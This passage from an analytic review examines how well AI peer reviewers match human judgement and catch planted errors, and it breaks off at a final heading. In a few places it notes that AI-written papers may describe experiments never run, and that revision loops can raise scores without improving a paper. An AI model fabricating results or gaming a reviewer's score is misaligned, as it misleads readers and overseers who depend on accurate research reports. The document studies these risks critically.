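The best-known claim that an automated reviewer performs as well as people comes from Yamada and colleagues. They tested their five-review Automated Reviewer, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and on papers from 2025. Decisions on the earlier papers might have been in the model's training data, but the 2025 papers could not have been. For a human benchmark, they used the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, treating one committee's decisions as correct and scoring the other committee's against them.

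| | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 73% | 17% | 52% | 0.49 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 65% | 45% | 17% | 0.62 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 66% | 63% | 52% | 17% | 0.67 |

The fall from 69% to 66% could be due to chance, since the error margins are 4 and 3 points. It could also have happened because the reviewer had memorised some decisions, or because that year's papers were harder to tell apart. In any case, prior exposure to the decisions can't explain most of the reviewer's performance.

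The human committee and the Automated Reviewer had equal balanced accuracy, but the committee was strict and the Automated Reviewer was lenient. The committee rejected half of the papers that a second committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer would have accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. If 250 of 1,000 submissions deserved acceptance, a committee with the human error rates would accept 120 of the 250 and about 128 of the other 750. The Automated Reviewer, at its 2025 error rates, would accept about 208 of the 250 and 390 of the other 750. It would find more of the good papers, but nearly two thirds of the papers it accepted should have been rejected, compared with about half for the committee.

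Yamada and colleagues report that the Automated Reviewer beats humans on F1 score, which combines precision (the share of papers the reviewer accepts that were really accepted) and recall (the share of really accepted papers that the reviewer accepts). F1 depends heavily on the share of papers in the sample that were accepted. In the 2025 sample, 44% were accepted, so a program that accepted everything would have scored 0.61, not far below the reviewer's 0.67. In the NeurIPS sample, about 27% were accepted, and the same program would have scored about 0.42. Much of the gap between the reviewer's 0.67 and the human 0.49 therefore comes from the difference between the samples.

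The balanced accuracies are not strictly comparable either. The human figure measures how well one NeurIPS committee predicts another's decisions on the same papers, while the automated figure measures how well a program predicts a single ICLR decision, on other papers, in other years, at a conference with its own standards and level of noise. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not exact", but argue that it is the only one possible, because only ICLR releases all its decisions and nobody has run a more recent consistency experiment. A fairer test would give the Automated Reviewer the duplicated NeurIPS papers and score it against the same committee's decisions as the human figure. Outsiders can't run that test in full, because NeurIPS keeps the reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors choose to release them.

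The data indicate that a fairly cheap model from 2025 distinguished accepted from rejected papers much better than chance, with a balanced accuracy similar to that of a human committee elsewhere. This finding is weaker than the paper's claim that the reviewer replicates human judgement "with high fidelity", especially because human committees don't replicate each other's judgements with high fidelity.

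### Automated reviewers agree with one another

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compares automated scores with individual human reviewers' scores instead of with decisions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 ICLR 2026 papers, and their scores had a correlation of 0.15 with human scores. The paper calls this weak, which it is in absolute terms, but two human reviewers of the same papers correlated at 0.14. Pooling two models that use the scale differently also lowers the 0.15 figure. Taken separately, GPT-5.1 correlated with human reviewers at 0.26 and Claude at 0.12, which was not significantly different from zero. On this evidence, an automated reviewer predicts a randomly chosen human's score about as poorly as another human does.

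The two models correlated with each other at 0.49, far above any of the figures involving people. The paper cites earlier work that found an average of 0.48 between automated reviewers. If the models had in common only what human reviewers agree on, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with a human, divided by the correlation between humans (0.26 × 0.12 / 0.18 ≈ 0.17, or about 0.22 using the smaller sample's human correlation of 0.14). The rest must come from preferences that the models share but the reviewers don't.

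Scores alone don't show whether those shared preferences are errors. Both models might give higher scores to papers with long lists of experiments, or both might detect a real fault that busy reviewers miss. In either case, the shared preferences limit how well a held-out reviewer's scores can show whether a review-and-revision loop improved a paper.

These correlations also limit what a panel of models can do. Averaging reviews helps to the extent that their errors are independent. If more models behaved like these two, with an average correlation of 0.19 with a human reviewer and 0.49 with each other, even a very large panel's average score would correlate with a single human reviewer's score at no more than 0.19 / √0.49 ≈ 0.27. For a very large human panel, that correlation would approach 0.42. All these correlations are uncertain because they come from only 60 papers, and the 95% interval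 for the 0.49 runs from about 0.27 to 0.66.

The automated scores were also much higher. GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and Claude 6.1, against 4.3 for the human reviewers, even though the models were prompted to keep "incredibly high standards" and accept only the best papers. If this bias is constant, it doesn't affect the measured gain in a paper's score, but it seriously distorts comparisons between an AI-generated paper's automated score and a conference's usual acceptance threshold.

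A larger comparison in the same paper measures how well human and AI review scores predict ICLR's decisions. It covers 8,015 papers that each had at least one human review and at least one that Pangram labelled as AI-generated. The average human score had an AUC of 0.82 and the average AI score 0.71, meaning that human scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one in 82% of random pairs, and AI scores did so in 71%. However, the models and prompts behind the AI reviews are unknown, and the conference reviewers who submitted them as their own may have chosen the scores themselves. The area chairs also saw all the reviews before recommending a decision, so both sets of scores influenced the outcome they predict. Chairs who distrusted machine-written reviews would have lowered the AI scores' AUC.

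Most papers also had more human reviews than AI reviews, and averaging more reviews reduces noise. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two of each, the AUC was 0.80 for human scores and 0.75 for AI scores, which narrowed the gap from 0.11 to 0.05. Across all 8,015 papers, combining all the reviews gave an AUC of 0.88, higher than either kind alone. The AI reviews may have added information of their own, but averaging more reviews would improve prediction anyway, and so would including every review the chairs read.

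### Errors in points, prompts and repeated runs

Hatzel and colleagues tested more papers and more kinds of reviewer. The 984 papers come from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences. About a third were rejected, and many datasets lack rejected papers. Six models reviewed every paper with five prompts, ranging from a bare request for a review to one that included the venue's guidelines and asked the model to act as a senior expert. The overall score runs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

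With the prompt chosen for each model, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the lowest error, at 0.65 points. Giving every paper a 2.5 produces an error of 0.68. When errors were averaged over the five prompts, no model beat this constant guess. The best two had an error of 0.74, and Llama-3.3-70B had 1.10.

This result is consistent with the correlations in the same study, most of which lie between 0.2 and 0.4, although it sounds worse. When a predictor with correlation r is rescaled as well as possible, its typical error is √(1 − r²) times that of a constant guess. For r = 0.3 the factor is 0.95, which lowers the error from 0.68 to about 0.65. A modest correlation can't reduce the error much more than that, and a badly calibrated scale easily cancels that gain.

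Hatzel and colleagues report a human error of 0.25, which would make people much more accurate than the models. That figure probably understates human error. Accepted papers in the set have two reviews on average, and rejected papers have 1.1. If the average used as the truth includes the reviewer's own score, the measured error will be too small, and it will be zero for papers with only one review. The human error of just 0.04 on rejected papers suggests that something like this happened. The human correlation of 0.26 is a better measure of how much reviewers agree.

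The choice of prompt made a large difference. On accepted papers, GPT-5.4-mini had an error of 0.58 with its best prompt and an average of 0.88 across all five. No prompt was best for every model, so a developer can't assume that a prompt that worked for one model will suit another. Even for a single model, the best prompt for accepted papers was sometimes not the best for rejected ones. As the wording changed, the models swung between being too lenient and too severe.

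Across repeated runs with the same prompt, a model's overall error and correlation varied by only about 0.02, but its scores for individual papers were less stable. Over three runs of the four open models, at least one score differed from the others for 40.5% of papers, and the highest and lowest scores were more than half a point apart for 22.1%. An automated reviewer can therefore be stable enough to compare large groups of papers but too noisy to judge a single paper or to show that a revision improved it.

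### Why published correlations range from about 0.1 to above 0.6

Other evaluations report much higher figures. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) had a GPT, a Llama and a Qwen model each review the same 50 ICLR papers. One model's scores correlated with the human average at 0.62, but another's correlated at −0.01. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports 0.50 in validating its review agent. *Beyond Imitation* reports the highest figure, 0.67, for a system called MLR-Combined on ICLR 2025 papers.

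| Study | Papers | Human score used for comparison | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* | 60, ICLR 2026 | Each single review | 0.12 and 0.26 (two models) |
| Hatzel and colleagues | 984, ACL Rolling Review | The nearest single review | 0.17 to 0.28 averaged over prompts, up to 0.39 with the best prompt |
| *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* | 50, ICLR | Average of the reviews | −0.01 and 0.62 (two models) |
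| *LLM-REVal* | 100, ICLR 2025, no middling scores | Official score | 0.50 |
| *Beyond Imitation* | ICLR 2025 | Human review scores | 0.46 and 0.67 (two systems) |

Better systems account for some of the spread, but much of it comes from study design. The simplest factor is whether a study compares automated scores with a single human score or an average of several. With a correlation of r = 0.18 between reviewers, moving from one review to the average of four multiplies any correlation with human scores by √(4 / 1.54) ≈ 1.6. GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.26 would rise to about 0.42 without any change in the model.

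The selection of papers matters as much, because leaving out borderline papers spreads out the remaining scores and raises the correlation. *LLM-REVal* used 50 rejected papers with scores from 1 to 4 and 50 accepted papers with scores from 6 to 9, although borderline papers make up much of a real conference. If human scores follow a normal distribution and a study keeps only papers more than 0.8 standard deviations from the average, an underlying correlation of 0.37 is measured as 0.50.

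Automated scores correlate less with human scores when the sample contains only accepted papers or only rejected ones. *Beyond Imitation* reports that, for ICLR 2025 papers, a system called MLR correlates with human scores at 0.06 within one of these groups and at 0.37 within the other. Much of an automated reviewer's agreement with humans on the combined sample therefore comes from the broad difference between accepted and rejected papers. This is discouraging for revision loops, because successive drafts of one paper differ far less than a typical accepted paper differs from a typical rejected one.

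*AI-Researcher* (2025), which describes a system for automated research, uses another favourable design. Its review agents were shown pairs of ICLR papers, one accepted and one rejected, and asked to pick the better one. Depending on the model, they chose the accepted paper in 66% to 91% of cases. This percentage would estimate the AUC if the pairs had been drawn at random, but the researchers selected them. With only 32 pairs, a result of 81% also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

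Hatzel and colleagues match each automated score to the nearest human score before computing correlations, which inflates the results. If each paper had two human scores and the model's score were pure noise, with all three drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the model's score would still correlate with the nearer human score at about 0.46. The inflation in their study must be smaller, because many of the papers have only one review and the models' scores are often well above or below the human ones. But the correlation between human reviewers isn't inflated in this way, so one model's average of 0.28 doesn't show that it matches human agreement, even though it slightly exceeds the human figure of 0.26.

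Contamination can also raise the numbers, because a model trained after ICLR released its reviews may have been trained on the scores it is supposed to predict. Yamada and colleagues checked for this with papers from after the training cutoff. The pairs in AI-Researcher date from 2021 to 2023, so they don't rule out contamination, and a model released in 2026 may have been trained on the ICLR 2025 reviews too. MLR-Combined's 0.67 is below the ceiling that Jiang and Ng's figure implies for ICLR 2025, so contamination isn't necessary to explain it. But it is close to the ceiling of 0.68 for ICLR 2026, so any assessment of the system depends heavily on whose estimate of human agreement one accepts.

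Developers also choose which result to present. Hatzel and colleagues report both the average over prompts and the best prompt for each model. For Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, the average is 0.28 and the best is 0.39. A study that tried five prompts and reported only the best would show just the higher number, and if it chose that prompt using the test papers, part of the advantage could disappear on new ones. Fitting a reviewer to human scores carries the same risk. A fair test of the Stanford Reviewer therefore needs papers that Jiang and Ng did not use to fit its weights, and testing it on work from another field or venue requires human scores from that field or venue.

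## Whether the criticisms are correct and whether errors are noticed

The writer in a review-and-revision loop acts on the reviewer's comments, which can be bad even when the reviewer's scores correlate well with human scores. The reviewer could ask for an experiment that the paper already contains, or overlook an error that invalidates the main result. Researchers need experts who know the paper to judge whether each comment is correct, and they usually need papers with known errors to find out what the reviewer overlooks.

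### Scientists judge the comments one by one

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours judging 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and covered the physical, biological and health sciences. The journals had released the human reviews of every paper. The authors had also posted each manuscript before review, so the AI and human reviewers assessed the same text.

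GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the papers as agents. They could open the supplementary files, figures and source code, run commands, and search the web, except for the publisher's sites. Each could make up to five criticisms per paper and had to support every criticism with quotations.

A scientist from the paper's subfield then judged every criticism in up to three steps. A criticism was correct if the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. The scientist gave each correct criticism a significance mark of 2 if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 if it was marginal, such as a typo, and 0 if the reviewer should have left it out. For those marked 1 or 2, the scientist also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it was correct, had a significance of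 2 and came with enough evidence. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
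| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more significant on average. GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human in fully positive criticisms was statistically significant (p = 0.009). The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human, and all three clearly beat the lowest-rated human. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases.

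Kim and colleagues consider the limit of five criticisms a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, but it could also raise their average rating. A reviewer limited to five points will tend to leave out the minor ones, while the human reviewers could list every typo, which lowers their average. Human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average and AI reviews 4.2. The scientists rated 544 of the top-rated humans' criticisms as fully positive and 259 of GPT-5.2's, so an author would have received about twice as many fully positive comments from the top-rated human. The requirement to quote evidence also gave the AI reviewers an advantage on the third criterion.

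The scientists' judgements also vary. Two of them independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but on significance only 59.9% of the time. Because most criticisms were correct, two raters would often agree about correctness by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is more reliable when one answer dominates, and was 0.82. Random disagreement largely averages out over thousands of ratings, but the label on any single criticism could easily be wrong.

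If 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms are wrong and its errors are independent, a review with four criticisms has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.862⁴) of including at least one wrong one. A writer that follows every comment would therefore act on a mistaken criticism in nearly half of all revision rounds.

### Recurring mistakes

The scientists also wrote free-text comments, and Kim and colleagues sorted the 260 that described weaknesses of the AI reviewers into 16 types. The most common, with 54 comments, was not knowing a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not releasing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The details were missing, but the expert explained that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

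In 37 cases the reviewer claimed that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a study of future air quality for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript included an equation and several lines on that correction. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the way agents handle long material. When the files exceed what a model can hold at once, it summarises them and loses details. The next most common complaints were that the three AI reviewers repeated each other (28 comments) and that their reviews were vague or wordy (24).

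These mistakes affect revisions differently. A writer that can see the whole paper can answer a false claim of missing material by pointing to the passage. A writer that accepts the claim without checking may add a second correction that conflicts with the first. An unreasonable demand is harder to dismiss because the facts behind it are often right. The writer of the particle physics paper might add a paragraph that no physicist needs, apologising for the unreleased data, and the reviewer that asked for it might raise the score, which in the score model is a rise in b with no rise in q.

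The 132 comments that praised the AI reviewers mostly concern laborious checks. The largest group, with 45 comments, was about statistics and methods, such as missing validation data or poorly reported uncertainty, and another 28 were about reading the source code. In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the main equation with the algorithm and the code and found that a reader couldn't tell which version the authors had run. No other reviewer had checked this, and the expert admitted that they don't regularly do so because it takes too long. A writer with access to the code could fix this kind of problem, and anyone could verify the fix.

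AI reviewers also recommend changes more often than human reviewers do, and the changes differ in kind. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* finds that human reviewers attach an explicit recommendation to 69% of the weaknesses they list, while the AI reviewers do so for 97% to 100%. This should help an automated writer, which needs instructions. However, human reviewers more often ask for clarification or rewording, while the AI reviewers more often ask for further experiments or analyses, which a text-only revision can't provide.

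### How much the reviewers overlap

To see whether AI reviewers find anything that people don't, Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the two criticisms in each of the 65,704 pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper. The model was right on 92.7% of the 164 pairs that people had labelled, and the published figures include a correction for its errors.

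By this measure, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews (95% interval: 16% to 35%). These unmatched criticisms were correct about as often as the others (82% against 84%) but less often fully positive (48% against 55%). So the AI reviewers raised valid points that the human reviewers missed, though these tended to be less important. The AI reviewers also missed many points that the human reviewers made. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of a given human reviewer's criticisms, about the same share as another human reviewer did (26%).

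The AI reviewers resembled each other much more than the human reviewers did. About 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. The gap is partly because the AI reviews were shorter, averaging 4.2 criticisms against 8.8 for the human reviews. If two reviewers each make 4.2 criticisms and each criticism has exactly one match, 24% of all possible pairs match (1 in 4.2). With 8.8 criticisms each, the limit is 11%. The AI overlap is nearly 90% of its limit and the human overlap about 30%, a ratio of three to one instead of six or seven. This estimate is rough because reviews vary in length and one criticism can match several others.

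A panel of AI reviewers therefore adds less than its size suggests. Three reviewers together raised 46% of the human criticisms. If each had independently had a 27% chance of raising any given criticism, together they would have raised 61%. The overlap also makes a held-out reviewer a weaker check, because it may share the mistaken objections of the reviewer that guided the revisions.

A longer review also overlaps more with human reviews just by making more points. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, GPT's reviews contained a median of 36 separate concerns, against 11 for human reviewers. GPT covered more of the human reviewers' concerns than another human reviewer did, but the two were comparable after an adjustment for length. GPT's coverage fell from 0.52 on ICLR papers to 0.33 on *Nature Communications* papers. Human coverage also fell, from 0.27 to 0.14, so the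 drop may be due more to the reviews in that journal than to a weakness of AI reviewers outside machine learning.

### What the AAAI survey measured

The AAAI trial collected opinions on far more AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues generated all 22,977 in less than 24 hours, for under a dollar per paper. They inspected the first results for 30% of the papers before generating the full set. Another model then checked each finished review for problems such as revealing an author's identity, and a person looked at the critical cases. Each AI review appeared alongside at least two human reviews.

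Authors, reviewers and chairs returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review, rating their agreement with statements from −2 to 2. On average, they rated the AI reviews better than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews' largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61), suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and to the research design (0.49), and thoroughness (0.48). Respondents rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), containing technical errors (0.22), and making wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

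Respondents thought the AI reviews were better at finding technical errors but also more likely to make them. Biswas and colleagues state in their abstract that respondents preferred the AI reviews on technical accuracy, but this preference applied only to finding errors in the papers. In written feedback, respondents complained about the misread equations and tables, and also said that the reviews were too long and did not separate major problems from minor ones.

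Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. This is weak evidence that the reviews were accurate, partly because only 575 responses from authors concerned AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers. Authors also had less reason to resent the AI reviews, since only the human reviews came with ratings that could help get a paper rejected. Authors did favour the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did.

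A survey also can't reveal errors that everyone missed. An author who receives twelve sensible comments will probably call the review thorough, even if it overlooked a mistake in the main proof that the author hasn't noticed either. Among reviewers and chairs, who had more to compare the AI review with, 46.6% agreed that it had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

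Authors' reports that a reviewer found specific errors are better evidence than ratings for thoroughness, because authors can check whether an error is real. Before the submission deadline for its 2026 conference, ICML provided optional AI feedback on about 4,500 papers. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that, in a survey of 733 of the researchers who submitted papers, 35% said the tool had found errors in their manuscripts and 31% said its feedback had led them to run more experiments. These researchers could ignore any comment they considered wrong, so their approval doesn't show how well an automated loop would work if its writer couldn't reject comments.

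### A randomised trial of feedback on reviews

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a trial in which ICLR tested AI feedback on peer reviews. The trial resembles a single round of a revision loop in which the draft is a review and a person revises it. An AI system commented on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews for the 2025 conference, aiming to reduce common faults, especially reviews that contained little information. The comments arrived about an hour after the reviewer submitted the review, and only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see them. The reviewer could then revise the review or ignore the comments.

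According to PCtipp's *KI beurteilt wissenschaftliche Arbeiten besser*, 27% of the reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions. The revised reviews were typically 80 words longer than those in the control group. Experts who didn't know which reviews were AI-assisted consistently rated those reviews as more informative and clearer.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey, but only when comparing all the reviewers who were offered feedback with all those who weren't, because reviewers who chose to revise may have been more diligent to begin with. The other 73% left their reviews as they were, so if revision itself added the 80 words, the average effect of offering feedback was 0.27 × 80 ≈ 22 words. The raters judged information and clarity, and a clear, specific criticism can still be wrong. The trial does show that people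 can use AI comments to improve a text by the standards of blind readers, at least when they are free to reject the comments.

### Do AI reviews beat the best human ones?

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) make the much stronger claim that AI reviews now surpass excellent human reviews on every measure they could construct. Their human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to review drafts before authors submit them to a journal. According to Times Higher Education's account of the study, they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from 2019 to 2026, which ranged from statistical to purely qualitative work, and had Claude Opus write a matching review for each. GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews in each pair using rapidPeer's criteria and chose the AI review every time. Three former journal editors judged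 ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed, including methods, theory and the weaknesses identified.

The editors' result comes from a small sample. If all three judged every pair, they made 30 judgements, and 87% is 26 of them. If those judgements were independent, the 95% interval would be about 70% to 95%. But three opinions on the same pair are not independent, and if they carried no more information than one, the interval would be about 56% to 97%. The editors' preference for the AI reviews is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

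It is also unclear what the judges' preferences were based on. Musgrave, an academic who reviews for international relations journals, objects in a newsletter that the judges didn't have the original papers, so they could assess how a review was written but not whether its criticisms were true. If a review said that a paper hadn't corrected for a known bias, the judges couldn't tell whether the correction was missing or was in the methods section. Kim and colleagues' scientists identified 37 false claims of that kind only because they knew the papers. Musgrave adds that King and Worthington didn't test whether the judges simply favoured the form of AI writing. He also argues that scoring by a rubric rewards exhaustive lists, while the best human reviewers concentrate on the few points that matter. Claude Opus 5.5 raised several of these objections when Musgrave used it to review King and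 Worthington's paper, which he concedes is a point in favour of AI reviews.

Using GPT-5.5 to judge Claude's reviews avoids the most direct form of self-preference, but the two models may still share biases that people don't have. Kim and colleagues' data suggest that AI judges can overrate criticisms. To avoid repeating the 469 hours of expert work, they built PeerReview Bench, a 78-paper benchmark in which an AI judge applies the same three criteria. On the criticisms that two scientists had rated, the models they tried as judges agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. Yet the benchmark's judge rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as fully positive, compared with 60.0% in the scientists' ratings. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures are 75.5% and 53.1%, and for Gemini 3.0 Pro 53.4% and 50.2%. The reviews and papers may differ slightly between the two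 tests, but that is unlikely to explain why the gap is 29 points for GPT-5.2 and 3 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. A judge that agrees well with people on average can still be too lenient towards particular reviewers.

Earlier comparisons of human and AI reviews had mixed results. King and Worthington cite one study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria, without knowing which reviews were AI-generated.

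Two studies at 2026 conferences are designed to avoid some of these problems. NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* has some reviewers use a language model freely and gives others more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing how the reviewers worked. The results will apply more to people who use a model than to a fully automated reviewer. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) compares reports written by AI tools and evaluates them for factual accuracy as well as usefulness, which a single preference vote does not separate.

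### Papers with planted errors

Expert ratings can reveal an overlooked error only if another reviewer or the expert notices it. In a planted-error test, researchers take a real paper, insert an error, and check whether the reviewer notices. Suppose a paper's results table shows a new method winning on four of five datasets, and the conclusion says that it usually helps. The researchers change only the conclusion, so that it says the method always helps. A reviewer can find this error by comparing the conclusion with the table, without outside knowledge.

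*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) automates this procedure. Earlier researchers inserted errors by hand into short excerpts, but this study uses software to alter complete papers and examines the full reviews as well as the scores. The alterations target the research logic, which a reader can check within the paper itself. As the title states, the automated reviewers failed to detect the faulty reasoning.

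In the score model, a reviewer that misses the error gives the original and altered versions the same average score. Since the altered version has a lower q, its b must be higher by the same amount. This matters for revision because repairing an error the reviewer misses does not raise the draft's average score, so a loop that keeps a new draft only when its score rises may discard the repair.

Comparing versions of the same paper with and without an error is also an efficient way to test whether scores respond to errors. If repeated scores of one version vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the error lowers every paper's expected score by half a point, about 16 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. But a reviewer might describe the error correctly without lowering the score, or lower the score without naming the error. A writer needs the written comment to repair the paper,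 while a system that selects among drafts depends on the score.

Detection rates were much higher in later tests. For the AAAI trial, Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark by altering published papers in five areas, from the paper's story to its significance. They found that their multi-step system caught many more of the errors than a single prompt did. BestHub's *AI Review Pilot at AAAI-26*, a summary of the trial, gives overall detection rates of 0.639 for the multi-step system and 0.429 for the single prompt. For errors in the story, the rates were 0.673 and 0.353. According to the same summary, human annotators confirmed only about 63% of the planted errors as detectable. If that is right, some alterations may not have created real errors, and missing them should not count against a reviewer.

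The highest error-detection rates come from medicine. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* describes a preprint by Ruslan Rust's team at the University of Southern California. The team extended a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers read papers on clinical trials without knowing that they contained planted errors, such as a flawed procedure for assigning participants at random. Those reviewers found 27% of the errors. Rust's team tested 15 language models, of which the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% and the weakest found more than half. In further tests on 58 trials published in 2026, the detection rate reached 99%.

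The comparison with people is not quite fair. Nobody asked the reviewers in 2008 to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found a reason to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the same point, noting that a model doesn't stop looking. The models also know current standards for clinical trials. For a revision loop, though, the 96% matters more than the human figure, because it suggests that the reviewer would show the writer nearly all such errors.

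The gap between a reported failure in 2025 and 96% in 2026 probably has several causes, including newer models and different kinds of error. Clinical trials follow well-known rules, so a model can check for randomisation, blinding and other standard requirements. No checklist covers whether a conclusion goes slightly beyond its evidence, because spotting that requires following the particular paper's argument. A typical machine-learning paper has flaws of both kinds, so neither result gives the detection rate to expect in a loop that revises such papers. Studies of deliberately unsound papers also give reason for caution, as Ananya reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (2026).

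In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, models from three companies read each review alongside a record of the planted errors and vote on whether it identified them. Another model call with the full paper settles the doubtful cases. The voting models all agreed in 91.6% of cases, and the second stage reversed only 2.7% of the verdicts. The procedure is therefore consistent, but its verdicts could still be wrong, since three models might all count a vague remark about weak evidence as identifying an error.

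### False alarms

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. A reviewer that objected to every sentence would catch every planted error. Let π be the share of a paper's claims that contain an error, d the share of those errors that the reviewer flags, and f the share of sound claims that it flags by mistake. The proportion of flags that are right is then

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 2 of a paper's 100 claims are wrong, and the reviewer flags 96% of wrong claims (d) and 5% of sound ones (f). On average, it will flag about 1.9 wrong claims and 4.9 sound ones, so only 28% of its flags will be right. Cutting f to 1% raises that to 66%. With the first reviewer, most of the loop's effort would go to sound claims, despite the 96% detection rate.

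Measuring f is difficult because real papers have errors of their own. Qazinform mentions a study led by Stanford researchers in which an AI tool found an average of 5.9 objective errors per NeurIPS paper in 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021. These included mistakes in formulas and calculations. Those counts may include false alarms, but when a reviewer flags something in the unaltered copy of a paper, researchers still can't assume that the criticism is wrong, so somebody has to check it.

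PeerReview Bench also shows the trade-off. For each reviewer, Kim and colleagues report precision, the share of its criticisms that are fully positive, and recall, the share of the human reviewers' fully positive criticisms that it also makes. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.8% but a recall of 26.6%. The Stanford Reviewer, which Vats and colleagues use as their held-out reviewer, made about 11 criticisms per paper, with a precision of 59.8% and a recall of 45.4%. Newer models were not consistently better, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 both had lower combined scores than the versions they replaced, though one of the drops was slight.

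Kim and colleagues' public tool, CMU Paper Reviewer, did best overall. With GPT-5.4 and a limit of 15 criticisms instead of five, it reached 95.5% precision and 42.3% recall, so the extra criticisms did not lower its quality by this measure. However, the same team built the tool and the benchmark, and the AI judge seems to be lenient towards at least one GPT model.

The right balance between catching more real problems and raising fewer false alarms depends on the writer. A writer that can check each comment against the paper, code and data can discard false alarms, so it benefits from a reviewer that raises more real problems, while one that follows every comment needs a reviewer that is rarely wrong. CMU Paper Reviewer lets an author dispute a criticism, which the reviewer then defends or withdraws. This works well when the author points to a passage the reviewer overlooked, but when the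 author is another language model, it may also persuade the reviewer to drop a correct objection.

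## Automated and human verdicts on papers written by AI

Most of the evidence on how well automated reviewers agree with people and catch errors comes from reviews of human-written papers. Automated reviewers may be much less reliable on papers written by a language model, which are the papers an AI scientist's loop reviews.

Among human papers, good writing is a clue to good research, because authors who are careful about one tend to be careful about the other. If polish correlated with soundness at 0.5, the scores of a reviewer that judged only polish would also correlate with soundness at 0.5, which would look impressive in a validation study. But if the same reviewer scored papers from a language model that writes fluently whether or not its experiments worked, the scores would all be high and would no longer separate sound papers from unsound ones. Real automated reviewers respond to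 more than polish, but whatever part of their accuracy depends on it will not carry over to these papers.

AI-generated papers can also describe in detail an experiment that nobody ran, a fault that is presumably rare in human papers. Conference reviewers mostly trust that the experiments happened, so there is no reason to expect a model fitted to their reviews to detect invented experiments more often. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, points out that developers evaluate autonomous research systems by having the manuscripts reviewed, which does not check whether the reported results hold.

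### When the reviewer and the writer are the same model

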